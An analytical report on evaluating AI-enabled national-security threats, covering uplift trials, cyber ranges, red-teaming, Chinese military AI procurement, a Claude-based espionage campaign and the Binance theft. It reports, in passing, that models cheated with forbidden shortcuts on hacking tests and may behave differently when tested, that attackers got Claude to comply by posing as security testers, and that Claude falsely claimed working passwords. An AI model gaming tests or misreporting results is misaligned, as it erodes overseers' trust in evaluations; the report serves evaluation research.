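The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) keeps the baseline comparison but warns that making it on release day does not settle how much harm an open-weight model may do later, because users can retrain the model and weaken its protections. It also notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites Kapoor and colleagues but still treats the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear.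 So Kapoor and colleagues' framework has changed what people say they should measure more than what they actually measure. Kapoor and colleagues had conceded that the framework does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### Benchmarks and simulated networks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Testers keep the tasks, the tools and usually the budget the same, so that differences in score reflect the models. In one set of hacking tests, UK AISI allowed every model 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. It measured the length of a task by the time a human expert would need, and estimated how long tasks could be before a model's success rate fell below 80 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the limit was 16 minutes. The fixed budget makes results comparable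 over time, but UK AISI acknowledged that it understates what the models can do, because a real attacker may use more tokens.

A benchmark doesn't involve users, so it can't measure uplift directly. It can also be a misleading measure of the model itself. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that all five models in one set of hacking tests had used workarounds or forbidden shortcuts, which can earn a score without the skill the task was meant to measure. Models are also getting better at telling tests from real use, so they may behave differently when tested.

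A cyber range is a more realistic test, in which the model attacks a whole simulated network. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for the institute's hardest range so far. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Unlike in earlier ranges, the builders planted no weak route for models to find.

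OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The median solution took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95 percent interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate runs from about 74 to 100 percent, so it may sometimes fail. But the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is far too large to be due to chance.

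Some of the test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and no security team was watching the network. The range was also smaller than most company networks, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no passwords but began, in effect, like an attacker who already has a foothold inside. But they had no internet access, which would have helped a real attacker, and AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". The test therefore shows that these models can work their way through a well-configured network once they have a foothold, but not whether they could get in from outside or avoid a security team that was looking for them.

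Many reports led with the fastest run, which took five hours. Some compared it with the five months AISI had spent building the range, as if the model had outpaced human hackers by that margin. Thesis9 objected that this compares passing a test with building one. The useful baseline would be the time and cost of a skilled human team attacking the same network.

Because the models worked without human help, the result is more informative about uplift than most evaluation results are. A person who can't hack at all but has such a model without its safeguards can in principle draw on everything the model did in the test. That person's baseline is near zero, so the uplift on a network like Zero Energy might be very large. An intelligence service that can already break into such networks would mainly save money and time. However, OpenAI gives the public a version with safeguards, and AISI said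 that its results do not reflect how the models perform with those engaged. The results are therefore stronger evidence about what would happen if someone stole the model or openly released one like it than about the product on sale.

### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, skilled people use a model or attack its safeguards. The organisers fix the target, the rules and the time, but the testers decide as they go what to try next. This freedom is the main advantage, because an expert can follow up a surprising result that no list of tasks would have covered. The exercise with Mythos on classified systems was an example of expert red-teaming. OpenAI combined benchmarks with expert assessments when it tested Astra against the "Critical" threshold in its safety rules. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from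 only a general goal.

Red-teaming is good at showing that something is possible, since one success is enough, but much worse at showing how much the model contributed. An expert who steers a model around its mistakes may credit it with the expert's own knowledge. There is also no baseline unless a second team of equal skill attempts the same task without the model, and Warner's comparison of hours with weeks lacks one. A failure is hard to interpret too, because the testers may have run out of time or ideas. Since the testers are experts, neither a success nor a failure shows much about what a beginner could do.

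Some testing companies turn their experts' knowledge into a fixed set of challenges, which makes comparison between models possible again. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. That is good evidence of progress between models. But the baseline is the earlier model, so the result doesn't measure how much either model would add to what a given attacker can do.

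### Uplift trials

An uplift trial directly measures what an AI system adds to existing means. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the system, so talent and experience should be about equal in the two groups. Both groups get the same task, time and other resources, so the difference in their success estimates what the system adds for people of that kind. The trial can't show what other kinds of people would achieve, or what the next model would add.

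*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) described what was then the largest public trial of this sort in a biology laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each person was in.

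The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with models did (5.2 percent), as did five without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Most of the other results leaned towards a modest benefit. In the task that most people completed, growing cells, 68.8 percent of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that models multiplied success in a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. More people with models than without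 also reached each of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, except one.

The trial does not show that the models were harmless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and did not ask anyone to join the tasks into one continuous effort. A model might have helped with the missing parts, or those parts might have stopped everyone, whatever help they had.

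The results were very different for biology problems that need only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared beginners with and without models on eight sets of such problems. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The two studies are compatible because language models are strongest at answering questions, which is only part of the work. The beginners in the laboratory also needed manual skill, and both groups there rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Citing Zhang's ratio as evidence that beginners can now make biological weapons therefore substitutes an easier task for the relevant one. But a group that already has the manual skill and lacks only knowledge might gain more than the laboratory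 trial suggests.

Zhang also found that models working alone often did better than beginners who used them. An uplift trial therefore measures the users' skill with the model as well as the model's ability, and the result can change as people get more practice.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues, based on trial runs with volunteers, that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense in such studies and that researchers should describe how AI changes the way people work instead of aiming for a single number. This argument has some merit, since the count of intermediate steps revealed a pattern that the completion rate had hidden. But an official who has to decide on a restriction needs some estimate of its benefit. If the researchers don't provide one, the official will have to guess it from their description.

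### What a small trial can establish

The difficulty is easy to see in an invented trial. Suppose 300 people take part, 150 in each group, and 5 percent succeed without the model and 8 percent with it. The difference is 3 percentage points, and its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone might move it, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 150 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 150) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points.

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about −2.6 to +8.6 points. The model may have hindered people slightly, or it may have raised their success rate from 5 to nearly 14 percent. The developer could truthfully report no statistically significant uplift, and a critic could truthfully report that the model raised the observed success rate by 60 percent. Either statement would mislead anyone who based a policy on it, because the trial shows neither that the model is safe nor that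 it is dangerous.

A trial like this can still be useful if someone has decided beforehand how much uplift would justify a restriction. If the threshold were 10 points, the trial would count against the restriction, because the whole interval lies below that. If it were 2 points, the trial would not settle the question. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rise from 5 to 8 percent, the organisers would need about 1,050 people in each group, seven times as many. Few funders would pay for eight weeks of laboratory work on that scale. A cheaper trial could use a task that more people complete, or count progress through its steps, but either change would make it a less direct test of the outcome that people fear.

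### Why results on older models date quickly

Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. By then the companies had newer models, and by the end of 2026 the models in the trial were several generations old. The researchers warned against using their figures to estimate the worst a frontier model could do.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes how AISI kept revising its estimate of how fast AI is improving at hacking. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of task a model could handle was doubling every eight months. Three months later it put the figure at 4.7 months, and then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded even that trend. At one doubling every 4.7 months, a model from a year ago could handle tasks only about a sixth as long as the current best. Those two models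 also scored nearly 100 percent on AISI's set of tasks, so it can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one.

The baseline also changes over time. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show, so their comparison group searched in a way that is becoming less common. Once an open-weight model is in circulation, the help it gives becomes part of the baseline, because later attackers could use it anyway.

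Evidence of danger and evidence of safety become outdated in different ways. A model version that has succeeded at a task can still do it, and anyone who has downloaded that version can keep using it. But a failure is weak evidence about what the next version can do. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra, its successor in the test, solved it in every completed run. Anyone who cites a failed attempt to argue for lighter rules should therefore repeat the test with each major release. If the argument is for a restriction and relies on an old success, the person making it should check whether the model still adds anything to what attackers can get elsewhere.

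### The national security case

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) shows how to word a claim so that tests like these can support or undermine it. It suggests requiring companies to write a "national security case" before they release a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model will not endanger national security once the public can use it. The main claim is broad, for instance that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. Narrower claims support it, and test results support each of those.

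In one of Ortega's examples, the company claims that a given system "cannot meaningfully assist a technical non-cyber expert" in a man-in-the-middle attack on critical national infrastructure. In such an attack, someone secretly intercepts messages between two parties. The claim specifies a system, a type of user, an attack and a target, so a reader can tell which test would be relevant. Ortega suggests supporting such claims with, among other things, an uplift study in which beginners with the model do no better than beginners without it.

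The wording also makes clear what would count against the claim. Under the proposal, any event that weakens a claim in the case is an incident, and the company must report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Ortega imagines a company that finds its model coaching a malicious user through an attack on an electricity substation. Its staff could check the event against the claims in the case, rather than debate whether it "could plausibly" lead to serious harm, as they would under a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Ortega regards the coaching as clear evidence that the claim is false. That goes a little too far, since the user might have managed just as well with a manual, but the coaching certainly weakens the claim, so the company would have to report it.

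Ortega acknowledges some weaknesses in the proposal. Companies would have a reason to make as few claims as possible, because each one creates incidents to report. A government reviewer could reduce this problem by requiring certain broad claims in every case. The proposal also sets no standard of proof for deciding when an event weakens a claim, and it does not say how it would apply to open-weight models.

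The word "meaningfully" needs attention too, because a company and its critics could read the same trial and disagree about whether the help was meaningful. A stricter version would put a number in its place:

> Among technically trained people without security experience, the share who complete attack A on a replica of network N within four weeks is less than 2 percentage points higher for those using version V of the model than for similar people who have only the internet. The model has its released tools, and its safeguards are switched on.

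To support this claim, a trial must produce a confidence interval whose upper end lies below 2 percentage points. Finding no significant difference is not enough. If the model adds nothing and 5 percent of people succeed with or without it, the organisers would need about 1,900 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of getting such a result. A company could reasonably start with evidence that is easier to gather. If the model fails at most steps of the attack even when experts steer it, a large uplift for beginners is unlikely.

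An official who wants to restrict the model can use the same sentence with "more than" in place of "less than", and would then need the lower end of the interval to be above 2 points. The invented trial with 150 people in each group supports neither version. Similarly, an army that wants to buy software for its intelligence analysts could state how many more targets they will correctly identify per day with the software than with their current tools, and test that before signing the contract.

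## Showing that a named actor can and would use it

Participants in an uplift trial attempt the task because researchers ask them to. Outside the trial, someone has to want the result, get access to the model and combine it with whatever else the mission needs. Anyone who claims that a model endangers a country therefore needs to say who would use it and give some reason to think that they could and would. Many speakers say only "adversaries" or "bad actors", which identifies the users as hostile but gives little information about who they are or what they can do.

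### What "adversaries" and "bad actors" leave open

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats a threat as intent multiplied by capability, so an actor with no intent or no capability poses no threat. It adds that actors differ in their data, computing power, talent and ability to work AI into their operations. To turn "adversaries" into a named actor, a speaker has to answer six questions about it:

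- What does it want? A criminal group wants money, so it needs a victim who can still pay. A state preparing for war may want the same victim's network to stop working.
- What can its people already do? Their skills largely determine the baseline, and so how much any model can add.
- What can it spend, on the model itself and on servers, staff and equipment?
- What data does it have? Software that recognises submarines by their sound needs recordings of those submarines.
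- Can its organisation act on the output? Somebody has to check the model's answers and have the authority to use them.
- How would it get the system? It might buy access, download the weights or steal an account. A hacktivist described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) worked with stolen API keys, which are codes that let a program use someone else's account. A rule about which countries a company may sell to does not stop a user with a stolen key.

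Multiplying intent by capability makes sense when the question is whether to expect an attack. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) had a different purpose and added scores instead. It scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, giving each up to 100 points for the actor's profile, the model's contribution and the real or possible impact. With addition, a curious beginner with no malicious intent who accidentally builds a self-spreading attack still scores high enough for someone to review the account.

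The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues warned that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, and that better detection may explain part of the increase, though a politician could easily quote the figures as showing that attacks had become more likely.

### A novice, a criminal group and a state

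If a model can find and exploit a flaw in a network, it mainly gives a novice the skill they lack. Among the banned accounts, technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8 percent of the variation. But 69 percent of the account holders used the model to develop tools, mostly malware, and only 54 of the 832 used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Most were getting help with preparation rather than with the intrusion itself. The data also cover only people who had already decided to try and whom Anthropic had caught, so we can't tell from them how many other novices would try.

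AI mostly helps a criminal group attack more victims, since almost any poorly protected company will do. Anthropic described suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. If each attempt takes less effort, a group like this can make more of them.

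A state usually wants something from a particular victim. In the same report, an operator whom Anthropic linked to Russian espionage pursued more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine's government and drone industry. When security software detected the operator's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer detected it. The operator also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. A novice could perhaps have stolen the same files but would probably have had no use for them. A military that wants to disable a network in wartime also needs the attack to work on the day its other forces are ready.

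These differences affect which policy makes sense. A company that repairs its software faster than its competitors may lead a criminal group to choose another target, but a spy service that wants that company's designs will keep trying. Closing stolen accounts hinders a hacktivist who can't afford an account more than a state that can run its own model.

Anthropic concluded that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, summarised this as state hackers losing their skill advantage over lone criminals. The cases show that some individuals can now run campaigns that once took a team. But Anthropic picked the most notable cases and said they were not typical misuse, so they don't show how many individuals can do this. They also don't show that the lone criminals matched the Russian operator in patience or in knowing what to steal.

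### Why having a system is not the same as using it

States often fail to adopt weapons that they know about and could in principle obtain. To explain this, the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). It holds that an actor needs enough money to buy or build a new technology, and an organisation that can change its recruitment, training or operations to suit it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational change, and few navies have ever operated them well. Suicide bombing costs very little, yet some long-established armed groups never adopted it, which Horowitz attributed to the difficulty of changing an old organisation.

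An organisation's ability to change is hard to measure before it changes. Horowitz used an armed group's age as one indicator, and critics replied that size would be a better one. If analysts choose the indicator after seeing who adopted a weapon, the theory can explain almost any outcome. Anyone who uses the theory in a national-security claim should say in advance what the actor would have to change, such as who may approve a strike, and look for signs of that change.

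Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, shared Scharre's view that AI is not a specific weapon, so an analyst has to apply the theory to one use of AI at a time. A downloaded model that writes fraudulent emails costs little and requires almost no reorganisation. A system that combines satellite, radar and sonar data to recommend targets is expensive and works only if several services share data and commanders are willing to rely on it.

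*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, explains why the organisational demands are especially heavy in war. It describes AI as a way to lower the cost of prediction, defined broadly as using available data to fill in missing information. A decision also requires judgment about which outcomes matter and how bad each possible mistake would be. As the cost of prediction falls, good data and judgment become more valuable, much as cheap printers increase the demand for paper.

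In the submarine example, AI may estimate that a sound has an 80 percent chance of coming from an enemy vessel. Whether that is enough to fire depends on what else could be making the sound and on whether the two countries are already at war. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected automation to work best where data are good and the goal is clear, as in much of logistics and administration. If the data are good but the goal is disputed, people and machines have to work together. The dangerous case is a clear goal with poor data, because commanders may automate the decision before the system is reliable. If the data are poor and the goal is disputed, people should decide.

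General-purpose models have weakened part of this argument since 2022. They can do useful work on tasks for which nobody has collected special training data, and they can lay out the considerations for and against a decision. But an enemy still hides its forces and plants false information, and a model can't settle how much risk of war a government should accept. Both problems are often easier for criminals, who can check whether a stolen password works and seldom disagree that their goal is money.

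In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and two colleagues at OpenAI (2026) similarly report that many of the senior security officials and experts they interviewed saw adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military assimilates it. He compared an unprepared force to someone who sits before "a bounteous feast" with a jaw that "is wired shut". This is an experienced official's opinion rather than a measurement, but it gives a reason to doubt any argument that infers an army's strength directly from its country's best model. The same doubt applies to promises of advantage, because American companies may lead in AI while American units go on working as before.

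### What Chinese military purchases show

Tenders offer some of the best public evidence of what a military is trying to adopt. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has collected them for China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). CSET's early study *Harnessed Lightning* examined 343 contracts for AI-related equipment from a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) later found 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. The later study also counted services, data collection and virtual reality, so the difference between the two totals does not measure growth in purchases.

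The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 listed a price, and those prices came to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 per contract. By comparison, China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. The number of notices rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20 percent (the study reports 16 percent).

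*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines what the PLA was asking for, using more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years. It concentrates on command, intelligence, communications, hacking and targeting. The PLA wanted software to detect American ships and submarines, predict political unrest from news and social media, generate and detect deepfakes, and recognise people by their faces or the way they walk. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for DeepSeek's models and American chips, and these requests are important evidence in the debate about chip controls.

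Many of the requests had small budgets, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues took this to mean that the PLA was trying out prototypes and did not expect all of them to succeed. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. The researchers could not tell whether the PLA adopted any of the results or how well they worked.

Public tenders also leave out classified purchases, so both studies probably miss the most sensitive systems. But they may count some ordinary software as AI. Many requests about network security never mentioned an AI technique, and Probasco and colleagues included those that called for collecting large amounts of data. Other researchers would find it hard to check these choices, since the requests are no longer online and the study does not cite individual documents.

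The PLA's own experts have described some of the difficulties. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on 59 articles that Chinese officers, engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. Many of them saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States but worried that the PLA was still behind in putting it into service. These writers may exaggerate problems to win funding, but they know the PLA better than outsiders do.

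The PLA is interested in decision-support software partly because its leaders distrust their officers' judgment. If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right, the software will not easily make up for that weakness, because someone still has to decide when to believe it.

This evidence supports the claim that in 2023 and 2024 the PLA wanted AI for a wide range of tasks and was paying for many small trials. It is too weak to show that the PLA can now find American submarines with AI. An American official could reasonably use it to justify testing how well submarines avoid new kinds of detection. Those tests would be useful even if most of the Chinese projects failed.

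### The espionage operation of September 2025

Evidence of actual use is stronger when somebody observes an operation. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group that used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the group to the Chinese state and confirmed what it called "a handful of successful intrusions".

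The hackers built a program that split each attack into small tasks and gave them to copies of Claude. They got Claude to comply by presenting the work as a legitimate security test. Claude searched the networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. People chose the targets and approved each major step. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

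Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. That figure covers only labour during the attacks, not the work of building the program. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building it the hardest part and said that people had to do it. The share of labour also differs from uplift. An older scanning program may do nearly all the work of checking a network for known flaws, but switching to a different program would change little. Klein also estimated that the operation would otherwise have needed a team of about ten, which comes closer to uplift because it compares the attack with the same work done without Claude.

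Some security experts wanted better evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that the report contained no technical traces for other defenders to look for and described familiar techniques that existing tools already detect. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in. Klein replied that the company had shared the traces privately with organisations that have agreements to exchange such information. That would help those organisations defend themselves, but the public still can't check the estimate of 80 to 90 percent.

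The objections cast little doubt on the basic finding that hackers used Claude in real intrusions. Anthropic could see the activity on its own service and had little to gain from inventing an embarrassing failure of its safeguards. The attribution to China is harder to assess. Klein cited similarities to earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and working hours of nine to six with weekends off, but did not disclose all the evidence.

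During the operation, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so people had to check its results. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that less experienced groups could "now potentially" carry out attacks of this kind. The evidence for this was poor in November 2025, because the group was state-backed and had the skill to build the controlling program. It improved the following September, when Anthropic reported that criminals and a lone hacktivist were working in similar ways and that anyone could download a ready-made controlling program. A claim about novices should therefore cite the later cases.

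News coverage also misstated the size of the operation. CyberScoop opened its article by reporting that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and only a few successful breaches.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Commentators connected the theft with AI before Binance had explained how it happened. On October 30, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reported a warning that the theft was the start of a wave of AI attacks. Three days later, Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reported that security experts believed North Korean hackers used AI to research targets and deceive people, and that the FBI blamed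 North Korea for this theft. Both reports could be true even if AI played no part in the theft, though someone who read only the second headline could easily conclude that the thieves had used AI against Binance.

Binance published its first account of the theft on November 3, and Cabral (2026) covered it in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*. According to the company, the hackers had begun the operation in June. They used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to take over the computers of two engineers, and eventually stole the money through the computer of a third.

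Ori Segal, the chief executive of the security company Cybore, went through these steps in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. On October 20 the attacker used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. In Segal's view, only this was new. The rest of the attack used established methods, including a malicious file, reused passwords and an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model".

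Segal shows that the attackers did not need AI of their own, but they could still have used some, for example to write to the engineers. The account also relies on what Binance chose to disclose, though a company has little reason to invent the embarrassing detail that its own tool helped the thieves.

"AI-enabled attack" could thus mean that the thieves used a model, or that they took over one belonging to the victim. A third version appeared in the headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, which blamed employees for letting AI write their software. If the thieves depended on a commercial model, its developer might have been able to detect and stop them. If they took over Binance's own tool, the remedy is to limit what such tools can access. Segal also recommended two measures that apply whether or not the attacker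 has AI: running unfamiliar code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards, and promising employees in advance that they can report a suspicious job interview without punishment.

The theft is better evidence about the baseline than about uplift. If a group can steal $6.3 billion mostly with older methods, it may have little need for a better model on a similar mission.

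### When there is little sign of use

When no one finds evidence of a threat, someone who warned of it can reply that the actor may be using AI in secret or may not be ready yet. Both replies are reasonable, but without further evidence either can excuse any failure to find the threat. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that outsiders can rarely verify what a military's AI does, and that states have reasons to hide some abilities and exaggerate others. Pruet and colleagues suggested that users may be slow to learn what AI is good for, just as factory owners once used electricity only to replace a central engine.

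How much a fruitless search should count depends on how likely it was to find something. Let *u* be the probability, before the search, that the actor uses the system, and *d* the chance that observers would have noticed such use. If they find nothing, the probability falls to

*u*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ud*).

If the probability starts at 50 percent, a search that finds nothing lowers it only to about 44 percent when the search had a 20 percent chance of detecting the activity, and to about 9 percent when it had a 90 percent chance. A search of public tenders for a secret military program probably has a low chance of detecting it. A study of how criminals broke into a hundred companies, with full access to the companies' records, would come much closer to the 90 percent case.

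Secrecy, delay and lack of interest should also leave different signs:

| Where to look | Secret use | Delay | Lack of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenders | Public trials stop, but the same suppliers keep hiring for military work | Trials of the same task continue without large orders | Trials stop, and the suppliers move to other work |
| Professional journals | Open discussion of a task suddenly ends | Officers complain about data, training or equipment | Officers argue that existing methods are good enough |
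| Units and exercises | New units appear with no stated purpose | Units test the system but keep their old procedures | Nobody creates posts, courses or exercises for it |
| Past operations | Victims or AI companies find traces of regular use | Investigators find traces of a few experiments | Thorough investigations keep finding other methods |

No single sign is conclusive. When public tenders stop, the project may have failed, or it may have succeeded and become secret. McFaul and colleagues noted that a company that completes a public PLA contract can gain access to contracts the PLA never advertises. Visible use can also mislead. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group that wanted to stay hidden would probably not have chosen Claude, and she suspected that the hackers wanted Washington to notice them. If she is right, their operation is weak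 evidence of how often such groups use AI when they want to avoid attention.

For the PLA, the small budgets, short deadlines and worried articles fit delay best. But the tenders end in December 2024, and models are far more capable now, so the delay may have ended since then for some tasks. To find out, an analyst should look first for larger repeat orders and changes in training. Other countries have time to develop countermeasures if the PLA is still running trials. But if it already uses the systems in secret, they need countermeasures now, and a restriction meant to stop the PLA from acquiring the systems comes too late.

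## Linking the capability to the outcome of a mission

China's tenders show that the PLA wants software to detect American submarines, but they don't show what the PLA could achieve with it in a war. Locating one submarine for an hour would achieve much less than sinking a whole fleet in one morning. Evidence that a system works, or that somebody wants it, isn't enough to show that it matters to national security. Anyone who claims that it does also has to connect it to the outcome of a mission.

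### Turning "AI will transform warfare" into a mission

"AI will transform warfare" could mean quicker aircraft repairs, cheaper drones or the end of nuclear deterrence. A claim about a mission must specify the target, the conditions and the measure of success, and allow for an opponent who adapts. For example, finding every missile submarine that an enemy has at sea is far harder than finding one, and the difficulty depends on the place, the time available, the forces on each side and whether a war has already begun. A sensor that works against an unsuspecting crew may fail once the crew changes its route or releases a decoy. The measure of success should be a quantity that the AI system would change, with a threshold set in advance.

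For example:

> By 2035, country X will be able to use AI to find, within 24 hours, all five missile submarines that country Y has at sea in a patrol area of a million square kilometres, even though Y keeps them moving and uses decoys. The chance of success is at least 90 percent.

This claim may well be false, but analysts can now work out what would have to be true for it to hold. The original sentence is consistent with almost any outcome, because every war changes something.

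### Campaign analysis

No navy can rehearse such an attack on real enemy submarines, so analysts have to use models. Scholars had practised campaign analysis for decades without an agreed definition when Tecott and Halterman (2021), in *The Case for Campaign Analysis*, defined it as the use of a model, together with techniques for managing uncertainty, to answer questions about military operations. They divided the method into six steps, which would apply to the submarine claim as follows:

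1. Question selection. The analyst picks a question that a model can answer and that bears on a decision. "How much would AI raise the chance of finding all five submarines in a day?" is such a question. "Is the ocean becoming transparent?" is too vague.
2. Scenario development. The analyst decides who is fighting, where, and after how much warning. A surprise attack in peacetime might catch several submarines in port, while after weeks of crisis most of them could be at sea.
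3. Model construction. The analyst writes down how the inputs produce the outcome. The model should cover every stage that the mission needs, so a model that stops at detection leaves out identifying the submarine, following it and sinking it.
4. Value assignment. Each input gets a number and a reason for it. Where the true figure is secret, as the noise of a modern submarine is, the analyst can use a range.
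5. Sensitivity analysis. The analyst changes the inputs to see which of them alter the answer. If a small change in one of them reverses the conclusion, that input needs better evidence before anyone acts on the result.
6. Interpretation and presentation of results. The analyst explains what the numbers mean for the original question and publishes the assumptions, so that a critic can replace one and recalculate.

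Analysts usually represent AI in a model of a mission by changing one or two inputs, such as the distance at which a sensor can detect a submarine. Running the model with and without that change shows how much AI improves the outcome of the whole mission, which may be much less than it improves the sensor.

### The claim that AI will expose missile submarines

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, which is a country's ability to strike back with devastating force after suffering a nuclear attack. Submarines armed with long-range nuclear missiles can stay submerged for months and are the hardest nuclear forces to find. If AI made them easy to find, an attacker might hope to escape retaliation.

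Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI opened their paper with a scenario of this kind, in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030 as it did before. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines first deployed, detection science would be fifty years beyond the level that planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

Pruet and colleagues offered this as an illustration, not a forecast, and their evidence is modest. Researchers had long tried to use AI to detect the slight magnetic disturbance that a steel hull causes. Generative AI had also shown some promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Such superconductors would make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

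The scenario also doesn't explain how faster research would affect the mission. "Ten times as fast" describes the pace of research, but a navy hunting submarines needs to know how far its sensors reach, how often they are wrong and how many it can deploy. Faster research might double a sensor's range, multiply it by a hundred, or show that physics allows little improvement. Building the sensors and bringing them into use also takes time, and the other side can use faster research to make its submarines quieter.

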